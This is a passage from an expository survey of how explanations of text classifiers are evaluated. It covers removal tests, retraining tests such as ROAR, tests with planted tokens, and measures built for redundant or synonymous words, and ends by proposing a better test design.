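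Edin and colleagues suspect that redundancy causes problems for other tests too. Sensitivity-*n*, for example, requires the scores of any *n* removed words to add up to the change in output. If either of two words is enough for an output of 1, no scores can pass with both *n* = 1 and *n* = 2, because the first requires each word to score 0 and the second requires the two scores to add up to 1.

### Searching for the best score

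If a high score on a test means that an explanation is good, one could search directly for the highest-scoring ranking instead of using an explanation method. Zhou and Shah (2022) do this in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* and ask why anyone should prefer a method that scores lower.

Leave-one-out already gets the best possible score on two published tests, so searching for a higher-scoring explanation is unnecessary. One test removes the top-ranked word and checks whether the decision changes. The other measures how well the scores correlate with the effects of removing each word alone. Zhou and Shah point out that the first test can't distinguish between explanations on a review such as "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", because no single removal changes the decision and every explanation fails. On the same review, the correlation test would favour an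 explanation that gives all three adjectives a score of zero.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency avoid this problem by removing several words. Zhou and Shah subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness and use beam search to find the ranking with the largest difference. They tested this on a RoBERTa classifier with film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and kept 100 partial rankings at each step.

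| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

One explanation can't always be optimal for both measures, since no ranking of "Superb, excellent, funny" is best on both. Zhou and Shah take their search's top results on both measures as a sign that one could be. For this review, their search picks "superb, excellent, funny", which puts both synonyms first. If we add "wonderful", the largest difference goes to a ranking that starts with one synonym, then "funny", then the other two synonyms, even though the classifier treats the words in the same way in both reviews. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues search for one measure at a time, which at least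 shows the ranking found for each.

Redundancy also makes the search harder. If beam search maximizes comprehensiveness but keeps only one partial ranking, it starts with "funny" because removing either synonym alone has no effect. It never finds the better ranking, which puts the synonyms first. For most datasets, Edin and colleagues needed to keep only five partial rankings to get stable limits, but for a collection of news articles they needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in those articles, like synonyms, have an effect only when removed together, but they haven't tested this.

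#### When the score becomes the goal

Zhou and Shah expected the objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. They report little sign of this. Their rankings also did well on average on other removal tests and were competitive in tests with a known answer. But most of those other tests share the assumption that removing important words should change the output, so good results on them are only weak evidence that the rankings are faithful.

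They also note that for any explanation method, one can design a test on which it scores best, by scoring other methods' explanations on how closely they match its own. Every test therefore relies on a definition of importance, whether or not its designers state it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency define importance differently for redundant words, and subtracting one score from the other produces a third definition that nobody argued for.

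A developer can also optimise the classifier instead of the explanation. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised both scores without changing the classifier's predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. Their method works because the top words alone and the text without them both look different from a normal text and from each other.

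The synonym classifier can illustrate how this might work. Suppose a test replaces removed words with placeholders, and a developer adds two rules to the classifier. It returns 0.85 if a text has more placeholders than words, and 0 if it has some placeholders but fewer than words. Real reviews contain no placeholders, so their outputs stay the same. If an explanation for "The film was superb, excellent and funny" lists "the" and "film", removing these two words lowers the output to 0, and keeping only them gives 0.85. The explanation gets perfect scores on both tests, as would any other pair of words from the sentence.

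Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use "soft" versions of both measures in *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for comparing explanations of text classifiers. These versions randomly perturb the important words to varying degrees instead of removing them completely, which the researchers consider more accurate. In their case study, with an XLM-RoBERTa classifier and film reviews, DeepLIFT did best overall on faithfulness, while SHAP agreed best with the words that people had marked. Perturbing words may keep texts closer to those the classifier was trained on, but it doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If an explanation ranks "superb" high and "excellent" low, "excellent" stays mostly intact and can still support the same prediction.

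### Removing words and retraining

When words are removed from a text, a classifier can react to the gaps as well as to the loss of evidence. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed separating the two effects by retraining. Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch, and measures its accuracy. Better explanations should produce a larger drop in accuracy.

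"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" introduced a test for image classifiers that retrains the model after removing inputs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, and most of the pixels were redundant for the task.

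If accuracy falls more than after random removal, Hooker and colleagues conclude that the explanation very likely found informative features. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed features were useless or other features carried the same information. For example, in "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", and a retrained classifier can learn to rely on that instead. So we can't tell from this result whether the explanation was bad or the text was repetitive. To address this, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing more and more features until a sudden drop in accuracy shows that all copies of the information are gone. This works only if the explanation ranks all the copies near the top, which a faithful explanation doesn't have to do.

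#### Recomputing the scores

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, changed the procedure to deal with redundancy. Their version, Recursive ROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and score the words of every text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and use it to score the remaining words.
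4. Mask another 10% according to the new scores, keep the old masks, and repeat.

Once "great" is masked, the retrained classifier has to use "liked". A faithful method should then rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it and performance falls. If performance doesn't fall below the level for random masking, Madsen and colleagues count the method as unfaithful. In the original ROAR, the same result doesn't show whether the method is unfaithful.

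They first checked this on artificial data that Hooker and colleagues had designed. Each example has 16 features:

*x*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · *z*/10 + *d*ᵢ · η + εᵢ/10

The label is 1 if *z* is positive. Only four of the 16 features contain any information about *z*, because *a*ᵢ is zero for the other 12. The noise η affects all the features, while each εᵢ affects only feature *i*. Madsen and colleagues used the weights of a linear model as its explanation. With Recursive ROAR, performance fell exactly as it did when they removed the four informative features first, but with the original ROAR it fell more slowly.

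This is less conclusive than it looks, because the other 12 features contain the shared noise η, and a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the informative features. A large weight on one of these 12 may describe the model correctly, yet the check counts it as a mistake.

Madsen and colleagues' main experiment covered eight datasets, two kinds of network (an LSTM with attention, and RoBERTa) and four importance measures: attention (for the LSTM only), the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients. They trained each model with five random seeds and summarised each result as a percentage, which is 0 if the measure does only as well as random masking, 100 if performance falls to its lowest level at once, and negative if the measure does worse than random masking.

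No measure was best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients scored 38% for the LSTM on film-review sentences but −14% on SNLI sentence pairs. It scored 57% for RoBERTa on the same pairs.

The two versions of the test differed most clearly on hospital records, which the networks had to check for signs of diabetes. The records average 2,207 tokens and contain many repetitions. The gradient didn't pass the original ROAR for either network, but it passed Recursive ROAR for both, scoring 57% and 58%.

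Redundancy is a plausible reason, but some of the gain on the hospital records could come from avoiding the noisy part of the ranking. Madsen and colleagues found that the importance measures mostly worked best for the top 10% or 20% of words and became noisy further down. The original ROAR has to use that noisy part in later rounds, while the recursive version computes a fresh ranking each round.

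#### Masking many words at once

Recursive ROAR is certain to handle all redundancy only if it masks one word per round. That would mean retraining a network for every word, so Madsen and colleagues masked 10% of the words at a time and tested one-word rounds for only ten words. The results sometimes differed greatly. On the longest of their artificial question-answering tasks, with words ranked by the gradient, RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 30% after ten words were masked one at a time, compared with 65% after about 30 were masked in one step. They conclude that the larger steps affect the numbers but not their main findings.

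In a very repetitive text, masking more words per round could reverse a result. For example, reviews of 200 words might each contain ten interchangeable words of praise, and an explanation might find only one of them in each round and rank the others last. At 20 words per round, nine rounds would mask 180 words but leave one word of praise in each review, so accuracy would still be perfect. Masking 180 words at random would remove all the praise from about a third of the reviews. The explanation would therefore do worse than chance, even though in every round it correctly identified a word that the classifier was using. At one word per round, it would remove all the praise by masking only ten words, or 5% of the text.

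### Which classifier does retraining test?

Hooker et al. and Madsen et al. both acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one whose explanation they are testing. Madsen et al. say their results describe a type of network on a task, rather than a particular network. *GANMEX* (2020) goes a little further, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

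When words are redundant, this difference can give the wrong explanation a better score on the test. Suppose every favourable review in a dataset contains both "superb" and "excellent", no unfavourable review contains either, and a classifier has learned to use only "superb". "Excellent" then has no effect on the classifier's output, even though the word predicts the label perfectly.

| Explanation | Correct for this classifier? | Accuracy after masking and retraining |
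|---|---|---|
| superb | yes | unchanged, because the new classifier looks for "excellent" |
| superb, excellent | no | falls to chance |

ROAR fails the correct explanation and passes the incorrect one. Recursive ROAR eventually passes both, because the classifier explained in the second round does use "excellent". But accuracy drops earlier with the incorrect explanation, so it gets the higher score. Li and colleagues' experiment with word embeddings had the same problem, because they also retrained their networks.

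Retraining is still a sensible way to test which words in a dataset predict the label, but it can't test an explanation of why an existing classifier rejected an application, because the retrained model is a different classifier. The recursive version has the same problem.

Retraining can also give the new classifier extra clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives the positions of the missing pixels as an example. Madsen and colleagues describe a similar leak for text. Explanations in these tests are usually for the correct label, so if "and" slightly favours a positive label, the test might mask "and" only in positive reviews. Any review that still contains "and" must then be negative, which raises accuracy. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

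For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is biased towards blurry explanations. Redundancy may contribute to this, since neighbouring pixels are often near-copies and a blurry explanation leads ROAR to remove a whole patch at once. A text explanation that spreads its scores over every word of praise would have a similar advantage, even if the classifier did not use them all.

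### Language models that list their own important words

Many people now classify texts by prompting a large language model, often through a service that returns an answer without probabilities. Comprehensiveness needs a numerical output, and retraining such a model repeatedly is rarely practical. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use a simpler test. They ask the model to list the most important words for the sentiment of a text, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". They replace those words with a marker for redacted text, open a new session and ask for the sentiment again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

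Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023, in the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on film reviews, two kinds of questions about a passage, and pairs of texts in which one may follow from the other. The results varied by task and model. For the largest Llama 2 model, lists of important words worked on the text pairs and one set of questions, but not on the film reviews. The researchers conclude that people shouldn't generally trust such explanations.

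The model is instructed to list a removal set, which is also what the test measures. This is an advantage over most uses of comprehensiveness, where the method may have been designed to find something else. But the model still fails if it leaves out a synonym. If a review contains "superb" and "excellent" and the model lists only "superb", it fails just as it would if it had listed "the". Repeated words aren't a problem, because the redaction covers every match. The test also doesn't penalise extra words, so a model could pass by listing every word in the review.

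Long film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so some of the failures there could occur because the model's list omits synonyms. One could test this by asking the model to list the important words in the redacted review. If it then lists "excellent", and redacting that word too makes the sentiment impossible to determine, the first list was incomplete rather than wrong.

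## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can use removal tests to score an explanation without knowing which words the classifier used. In other tests, they start with a classifier whose important words they already know, because they planted them or can see part of how the classifier works, and check whether the explanation identifies those words. When words are redundant, the researchers still have to decide which answers to count as correct.

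### A network with a visible selection

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, wanted such a test for a network trained on real text, because they worried that networks trained on artificial tasks might learn simpler functions. They also rejected the common assumption that a good sentiment classifier relies on sensible adjectives, because a test based on it would penalize an explainer for correctly identifying an odd word that the classifier used.

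The test used three networks, one each for appearance, aroma and palate, of a type that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced in 2016. In each network, a selector picks some of the tokens in a beer review, and a predictor uses only those tokens to rate that aspect of the beer from 0 to 1. Training rewards accurate ratings and short, unbroken selections, but it doesn't use labels for which tokens to pick.

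Unselected tokens can still affect the rating, because the selector takes the whole review as input and its choice can carry information about the tokens it leaves out. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. In their example, a network selects only "very" from "very good" and returns 1, and selects only "not" from "not good" and returns 0.1. If "good" appears without either word, the network selects it and returns 0.8. "Good" matters to all three ratings, although the network selects it only in the last case.

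To exclude handshakes, they gave the network its own selection as if it were a complete review. They kept the original review only if the network selected all the same tokens again. The network in the example fails this check, because it selects nothing from "very" alone and returns 0.5. The check removed 15.9% of the reviews for appearance, 72.0% for aroma and 39.2% for palate. Some of the removed reviews probably involved no handshake, since a review also fails if the network only drops a "the" the second time.

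Next, they removed each token from the selection and ran the predictor on the rest. If the rating changed by at least 0.1, the smallest step between ratings in the data, they called the token clearly relevant. They kept only reviews with at least one such token, and most had one or two.

An explainer makes an error if its top-ranked token is an unselected one, or if it ranks any unselected token above a clearly relevant one. Selected tokens below the threshold can go anywhere. Camburu and colleagues report three measures:

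- how often the top token is an unselected one;
- how often at least one unselected token ranks above a clearly relevant one;
- how many unselected tokens, on average, rank above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant one.

The explainers tested were LIME, SHAP and L2X. L2X trains a second network to pick the tokens that carry the most information about the classifier's output, and the number of tokens it picks must be set in advance. This number was set to 23, 18 and 13 for the three aspects, the average numbers of tokens that people had marked in a sample of the reviews.

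| Aspect | Explainer | Top token unselected | At least one misranking | Average tokens misranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | LIME | 4.24% | 24.39% | 7.02 |
| | SHAP | 4.74% | 16.81% | 1.16 |
| | L2X | 6.58% | 28.85% | 3.54 |
| Aroma | LIME | 14.79% | 32.08% | 12.74 |
| | SHAP | 4.24% | 13.53% | 0.83 |
| | L2X | 12.95% | 31.61% | 4.41 |
| Palate | LIME | 2.92% | 13.93% | 3.48 |
| | SHAP | 2.65% | 9.20% | 9.25 |
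| | L2X | 12.77% | 29.83% | 3.70 |

SHAP did best on seven of the nine measures. Its average of 9.25 for palate looks like a mistake in the published table. If only 9.2% of the reviews have any misranking, that average implies a standard deviation of at least 29, but the table gives 9.70.

In one palate review, "gorgeous" was the only clearly relevant token. LIME and SHAP ranked the unselected words "mouthfeel" and "lacing" first, and L2X left "gorgeous" out of its top 13. A person judging the explanations by plausibility might have approved, since "mouthfeel" is a sensible word in a palate rating.

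### Errors that may be correct answers

The test measures whether explainers find the tokens that the network selected for a given review. Camburu and colleagues designed it for methods that look for sufficient subsets, and included LIME and SHAP because other researchers compare all these methods directly. But LIME and SHAP average over many altered copies of a review, and an unselected token can matter in copies that lack the selected tokens.

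The rule classifier shows how this produces errors. We can rewrite it as a selector, which picks the words of the first rule that applies, and a predictor. The selector picks "very" and "good" from "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", and it picks them again when given only those two words. Removing "very" from the selection lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.6, and removing "good" lowers it to 0, so both words are clearly relevant. But the Shapley values rank the unselected word "nice" above "very", which the test counts as a misranking. Leave-one-out passes the test because it gives "nice" a score of 0.

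If we delete the classifier's rule that gives 0.6 for "good" alone, the selection and the output for this sentence stay the same, but the Shapley values become 0.467 for "nice" and 0.217 each for "very" and "good". The top-ranked word is now "nice", which was not selected, although every score is exactly right. Camburu and colleagues consider this the most dramatic kind of failure.

These tests can also unfairly penalize explainers that look for sufficient subsets of words. Suppose a network selects only "superb" from a review that also says "excellent", but would select "excellent" if "superb" were missing. Either word is sufficient alone, but an explainer that names "excellent" fails the test because the network did not select that word.

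Nobody knows how many of the errors in the table arose in this way. One could find out by removing the selected tokens from each review and running the network again. If the network then selects "mouthfeel" and changes its rating, LIME and SHAP found a backup. If "mouthfeel" makes no difference in any of many shortened copies of the review, they probably made a real mistake.

### Redundancy that the threshold removes

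Requiring at least one clearly relevant token removed 73.2% of the remaining reviews for appearance, 58.0% for aroma and 66.5% for palate. About 23%, 12% and 20% of the original reviews passed both checks.

The threshold relies on removing one token at a time, so it has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If the network selects both "superb" and "excellent" and either alone is enough, neither token counts as clearly relevant. Unless another selected token passes, the review drops out of the test. Reviews also drop out when the network selects many tokens that each contribute a little. The published numbers don't show how many reviews were dropped for each reason.

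Some reviews whose selected words overlap stay in the test. If the network selects "superb", "excellent" and "funny", and behaves like the synonym classifier, "funny" passes the threshold with a change of 0.25. An explainer then gets a full score for ranking "funny" first, even if it ranks "superb" and "excellent" below "the" and "film".

Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that a token below the threshold may be essential in combination with others. They chose a strict threshold so that they would penalise an explainer only when they could guarantee that it had made an error. They also say that passing the test doesn't prove an explainer is reliable in general.

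### The subsets in between

That guarantee depends on a proof that the reselection check rules out handshakes. If the network is given only the selected tokens and selects all of them again, it returns the same rating as for the full review. Camburu and colleagues conclude from this that no unselected token has any effect. But the check compares only the full review and the selection, and the network could behave differently on the sets of tokens in between.

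Suppose a selector picks "good" if a text contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and picks nothing if it contains only one. The predictor returns 0.6 for "good" and 0 for an empty selection. The text is "It never fails to be good."

| Kept alongside "good" | Selection | Output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | good | 0.6 |
| never | nothing | 0 |
| fails | nothing | 0 |
| never, fails | good | 0.6 |

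The network selects "good" from the full text and again from "good" alone, so the text passes the check. "Good" also exceeds the threshold. "Never" and "fails" therefore count as having no effect under the test, although removing either one lowers the output by 0.6. An explainer that ranked "never" first because of that drop would fail the test.

The proof goes wrong when it moves from single tokens to groups. It assumes that removing a token in a handshake by itself must change the rating. It then removes all unselected tokens together and treats an unchanged rating as evidence about each of them. "Never" and "fails" cancel each other out, so removing both leaves the rating unchanged even though removing either one alone would change it.

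Removing the unselected tokens one at a time would expose this pair and would take roughly a hundred extra runs for a typical review. Adding random groups would catch some larger combinations. It is unknown whether the real networks had learned anything like this. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes the tests more modestly as "sanity tests" and includes an example of a selector-predictor model that doesn't always select a sufficient subset.

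### Planting words in the training data

Instead of looking for the important words in a trained network, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, decide in advance what they should be. They add invented tokens to some of the training texts and set the label according to a rule. They tried three rules:

- one token determines the label by itself;
- a token determines the label only if a second, "context" token is also present;
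- two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They applied each rule to short film reviews (SST2), longer film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that use a pair of tokens, they also put just one of the two into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the networks would learn that one token isn't enough.

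To check that the networks had learned the rules, they used test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Networks trained on the altered data got at least 99.7% of these right, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of planted tokens among an explainer's top-ranked one or two. These are some of the results for the short reviews:

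| Method | One token, BERT | One token, LSTM | Token in context, BERT | Token in context, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

A method that did well on one network or rule often did badly on another, so Bastings and colleagues warn against relying on tests with a single planted token.

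None of the rules makes a token redundant. The pairs do the opposite, since both tokens are necessary. Precision would also be a poor measure for a pair in which either token is enough, because a method that correctly returned one sufficient token and then an ordinary word would score 0.5, the same as a method that missed half of a necessary pair.

The tests contained some accidental redundancy. The planted token sets the label of a randomly chosen review, so in about half of the cases the review's own wording supports the same label, and removing the token may leave the prediction unchanged. Bastings and colleagues also tested texts in which the planted label always contradicts the original one and got very similar results, so this overlap doesn't seem to explain their findings.

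### Many copies of one cue

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) assign random labels to beer reviews, then change every article to "the" in reviews labelled favourable and to "a" in those labelled unfavourable. Nothing else in the text predicts the label, so a network that reaches high accuracy must be using the articles.

Zhou and colleagues object that removal tests fail when either of two inputs is enough for the prediction, but their own design has far more redundancy. Articles, which serve as the cue, make up 7.9% of the words, so a long review contains many of them, and a network could predict the review's label from any one.

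The test adds up the attention on all the articles, so the result doesn't depend on how an explanation divides credit among them. In a network with over 97% accuracy, the articles should receive nearly all of the attention, but they received only 8.6%, barely more than their share of the words. Because the test uses only the total, it can't show whether an explanation divides the credit correctly. The network's high accuracy proves that it uses at least one article, but not which one or how many.

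They also tested networks that select words before predicting, like the one in the beer-review test above. In this test, each selection should include at least one article and, if it is long enough, as many as possible. Most of these networks came close to the best possible result on both counts.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. All the articles in the other half were also "a" or "the", but at random. One type of selecting network sometimes picked the random articles and missed the useful ones. This is worse than leaving out a redundant copy, because it suggests that the network uses words it ignores.

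Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing graded redundancy, using photographs of birds. They give each photograph a new label that agrees with the original with probability *r*, then add an artefact, such as a watermark, that always matches the new label. As *r* rises from 0.5 to 1, the bird becomes a second source of the same information. They derive that, for a perfect classifier, the artefact should get at least 1.5 − *r* of the total Shapley value. At *r* = 1, any share from 50% to 100% is acceptable, depending on how much the network also learned about the birds. SHAP's score for watermarks fell as *r* rose, as it should, but its scores for other artefacts showed no clear trend.

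### Checking only the total

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) use models that add up the outputs of separate parts. Each part uses its own small set of features, and its output is known exactly. If a part depends on several features, an algorithm called MatchEffects groups those features' scores and compares only their total with the part's output.

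For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the rule classifier would count as one part with an output of 0.7. Scores for "good" and "nice" get full marks if they add up to 0.7, whether they are 0.3 and 0.4, 0.7 and 0, or 1.7 and −1. Leave-one-out fails because its scores add up to only 0.1. The comparison detects when redundancy makes the total credit too low, but it doesn't test how the credit is divided within a group.

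Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 random formulas and also trained models on several real datasets, none of them text. SHAP did best, and all the explainers did worse as the number of features and interactions grew. SHAP has a built-in advantage here, because exact Shapley values for the features of a separate part always add up to that part's contribution, so any error must come from estimating them. The features in the random formulas were statistically independent, so the experiment didn't cover features that carry the same information in the data.

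| Test | Where redundancy occurs | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues | by accident, between selected and unselected tokens | clearly relevant tokens above all unselected ones |
| Bastings and colleagues | by accident, when a review already supports the planted label | all planted tokens at the top |
| Zhou and colleagues | among many copies of one cue | nearly all credit to the copies together, or a selection with at least one copy |
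| Carmichael and Scheirer | in random formulas, without control over the amount | the right total for each group |

### Measures designed for redundancy

Two recent measures focus on what happens to an explanation when features overlap. Both reward explanations that stay the same, which isn't always correct.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose the Explanation Reliability Index, whose redundancy version is called ERI-R. They create a near-copy *x*ⱼ of a numerical feature *x*ᵢ:

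*x*ⱼ = α*x*ᵢ + √(1 − α²) · *Z*

where *Z* is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how close the copy is. They explain the input with both features and delete the copy's score. They then merge the two features into one and explain the merged input. The average distance between the two explanations is the drift Δ, and ERI-R is 1/(1 + Δ), so 1 is the best score.

For text, the nearest equivalent is to delete a synonym. In "Superb, excellent, funny", the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.25. Deleting the score for "excellent" leaves 0.3 and 0.25, but the Shapley values for "Superb, funny" are 0.6 and 0.25, so the drift is 0.3 and the reliability score is 0.77. The leave-one-out score for "superb" changes from 0 to 0.6, which gives a reliability score of 0.63. The test penalizes both methods for correctly giving "superb" more importance once its synonym is gone. If the rule added the score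 for "excellent" to the score for "superb" instead of deleting it, the Shapley values would have no drift.

Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that ignores the input and always returns the same scores gets a perfect reliability score of 1, so they call reliability necessary but not sufficient. MCIR, the method that does best in their tables, has zero drift by construction, so its perfect score isn't an experimental finding. They tested on brain recordings, movement data, electricity demand and small photographs, but not on text. The redundancy they study is also correlation in the data, and a classifier may still use two correlated features in different ways.

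In *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) remove the top-ranked feature, retrain the model and rank the remaining features again, repeating this until two are left. They use the Normalized Movement Rate (NMR), from earlier work, to measure how much the order changes, from 0 for a stable ranking to 1 for an unstable one. They also add a new ranking that favours features that reach the top soon after others are removed.

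They applied this to models that predicted a person's sex from nine heart measurements, using data from 2,000 people. Five types of model had almost the same accuracy, about 84%, but SHAP's rankings had movement rates from 0.14 to 0.58. The new ranking agreed better than SHAP's with the size of the known differences between men's and women's hearts, with a rank correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.38. However, a model may rely on the measurements in a different order, so this agreement doesn't show which ranking better describes the models.

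A correct ranking can shift when a word is deleted. In the rule classifier's second sentence, leave-one-out gives "good" 0.2 and "nice" 0. Deleting "very" changes the scores to 0 for "good" and 0.1 for "nice". The order reverses because the phrase "very good" is gone, and both rankings are right. A large shift therefore doesn't always mean that an explanation lacks robustness to redundancy, although the German research centre DFKI, which lists the movement rate in a catalogue of tests, interprets it that way. Retraining makes the shifts even harder to interpret, since each new ranking describes a new model.

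There may also be a limit to how stable a ranking can be. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can order every feature while being both faithful to the model and stable across retraining. Averaging over several models gives stable results, but features that play the same role then tie. A fair test should therefore allow two synonyms to tie.

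Instability can still help identify correlated features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) divides the variation in a feature's SHAP values across several models by the feature's overall importance. A feature with high importance and high variation probably belongs to a correlated group. This method requires several trained models and can't show whether a particular classifier treats two words as interchangeable.

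### What an adequate test would contain

A better test can combine planted tokens and random labels with a full record of how the trained classifier responds to them. It needs four kinds of pair, matched so that the full text always gives the same output:

| Pair | Neither | *a* | *b* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
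| One-way: *b* makes *a* redundant | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gated: *b* switches *a* off | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the gated case, a third token *c* adds 0.6 and stays in the text throughout. Without it, the output for the full text would be 0, and there would be no prediction to explain.

The training texts should include some with *a* alone, some with *b* alone, some with both and some with neither. If *a* and *b* always occur together, the classifier can get every label right by learning only one of them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues note in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that redundancy can leave informative features unused. The tester should also insert the two tokens independently of each other, so that any redundancy comes from the classifier and not from the text.

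For a classifier that returns probabilities, the tester can add 0.05 to every number in the table and use each result as the share of matching texts labelled favourable. For example, 35% of the texts with only *a* from the one-way pair would be labelled favourable. This keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, where they would level off, and leaves every word score unchanged.

The tester should check what the trained classifier learned by running it on all four combinations of each pair, or all eight combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, in several hundred different texts. The outputs should match the table within a stated tolerance. This check is needed because high accuracy on complete texts is weak evidence of how the classifier handles texts with one token missing. In the experiment with invented Portuguese tokens described earlier, tokens meant to work only together each had a sizeable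 effect alone.

**A test's designer should state which answer the test accepts.** Each kind of explanation has its own correct result, which follows from the four outputs. The table below lists the scores for *a*, then *b*. The sets use a threshold of 0.6, and the LIME scores are for long texts.

| Explanation | Either | Both | One-way | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.3 | 0, −0.3 |
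| Shapley value | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.15, −0.15 |
| LIME, default weights | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.38 | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.11, −0.19 |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | {*a*}, {*b*} | {*a*, *b*} | {*b*} | {*c*} |
| Minimal removal sets | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*}, {*b*} | {*b*} | {*c*} |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Bivariate Shapley (*a* given *b*, *b* given *a*) | 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0, 0.15 | 0, −0.15 |

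A tester can now distinguish a faulty explainer from an unsuitable one. If a SHAP program returns 0.5 and 0.1 for the "either" pair, it has estimated the Shapley values badly. If it returns 0.3 for all four tokens in the "either" and "both" columns, it has estimated them correctly, but someone who needs to tell those pairs apart should use a different method.

Some results in the table need further checks. Leave-one-out scores *a* at 0 in three of the four columns, the same as a word that the classifier ignores, so the test should include a planted token with no effect. The interaction index is −0.3 for both the one-way and the gated pair. The score for *b* distinguishes them, since it is positive when *b* supplies evidence and negative when *b* only cancels the effect of *a*. The sufficient subsets for the one-way pair leave out *a* at a threshold of 0.6, but lowering the threshold to 0.3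 adds the subset {*a*}.

The table has no row for gradient methods or attention because the four outputs don't determine their scores. A tester can still report which row their scores are closest to on each pair.

One test adds interchangeable tokens and tracks how their ranks change. It should include a third and a fourth copy, because with only two, removing both reveals the overlap. It also needs an independent token worth 0.25. The calculations in the section on averaging predict that each copy should fall below that token at the second copy for leave-one-out and LIME, and at the third for Shapley values. An explainer passes if its ranks change when its own definition predicts they will, although ERI-R and the movement rate would penalise the same change.

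Copying a token in the "both" pair is also a useful test. With one extra copy of *a*, the Shapley value of *b* should rise from 0.3 to 0.4, while that of each copy of *a* should fall from 0.3 to 0.1. There are now two minimal sufficient subsets, and both contain *b*, so SIS, the search procedure from Carter and colleagues, will find only one of them.

Many explainers use random samples, so ranks can also change between runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes a measure of how stable a ranking is over repeated runs and reports consistent results even with few runs. The tester should measure this variation before adding copies, and count only larger changes as effects of the copies.

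A test report should state how words were removed, because the removal method can change the result as much as the choice of explainer. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues on BERT with short reviews, LIME's precision for a token in context was 0.88 when it replaced words with the "unknown word" symbol, but 0.62 when it used the mask symbol. They suspect that the mask symbol did worse because BERT had not seen it during its training for the task. Deleting words gave lower precision on average than replacing them. The tester should therefore measure the four outputs of each pair with the same removal method as the explainer. If those outputs no longer match the design, the tester has to recalculate the expected scores from them before marking the explanation as wrong.
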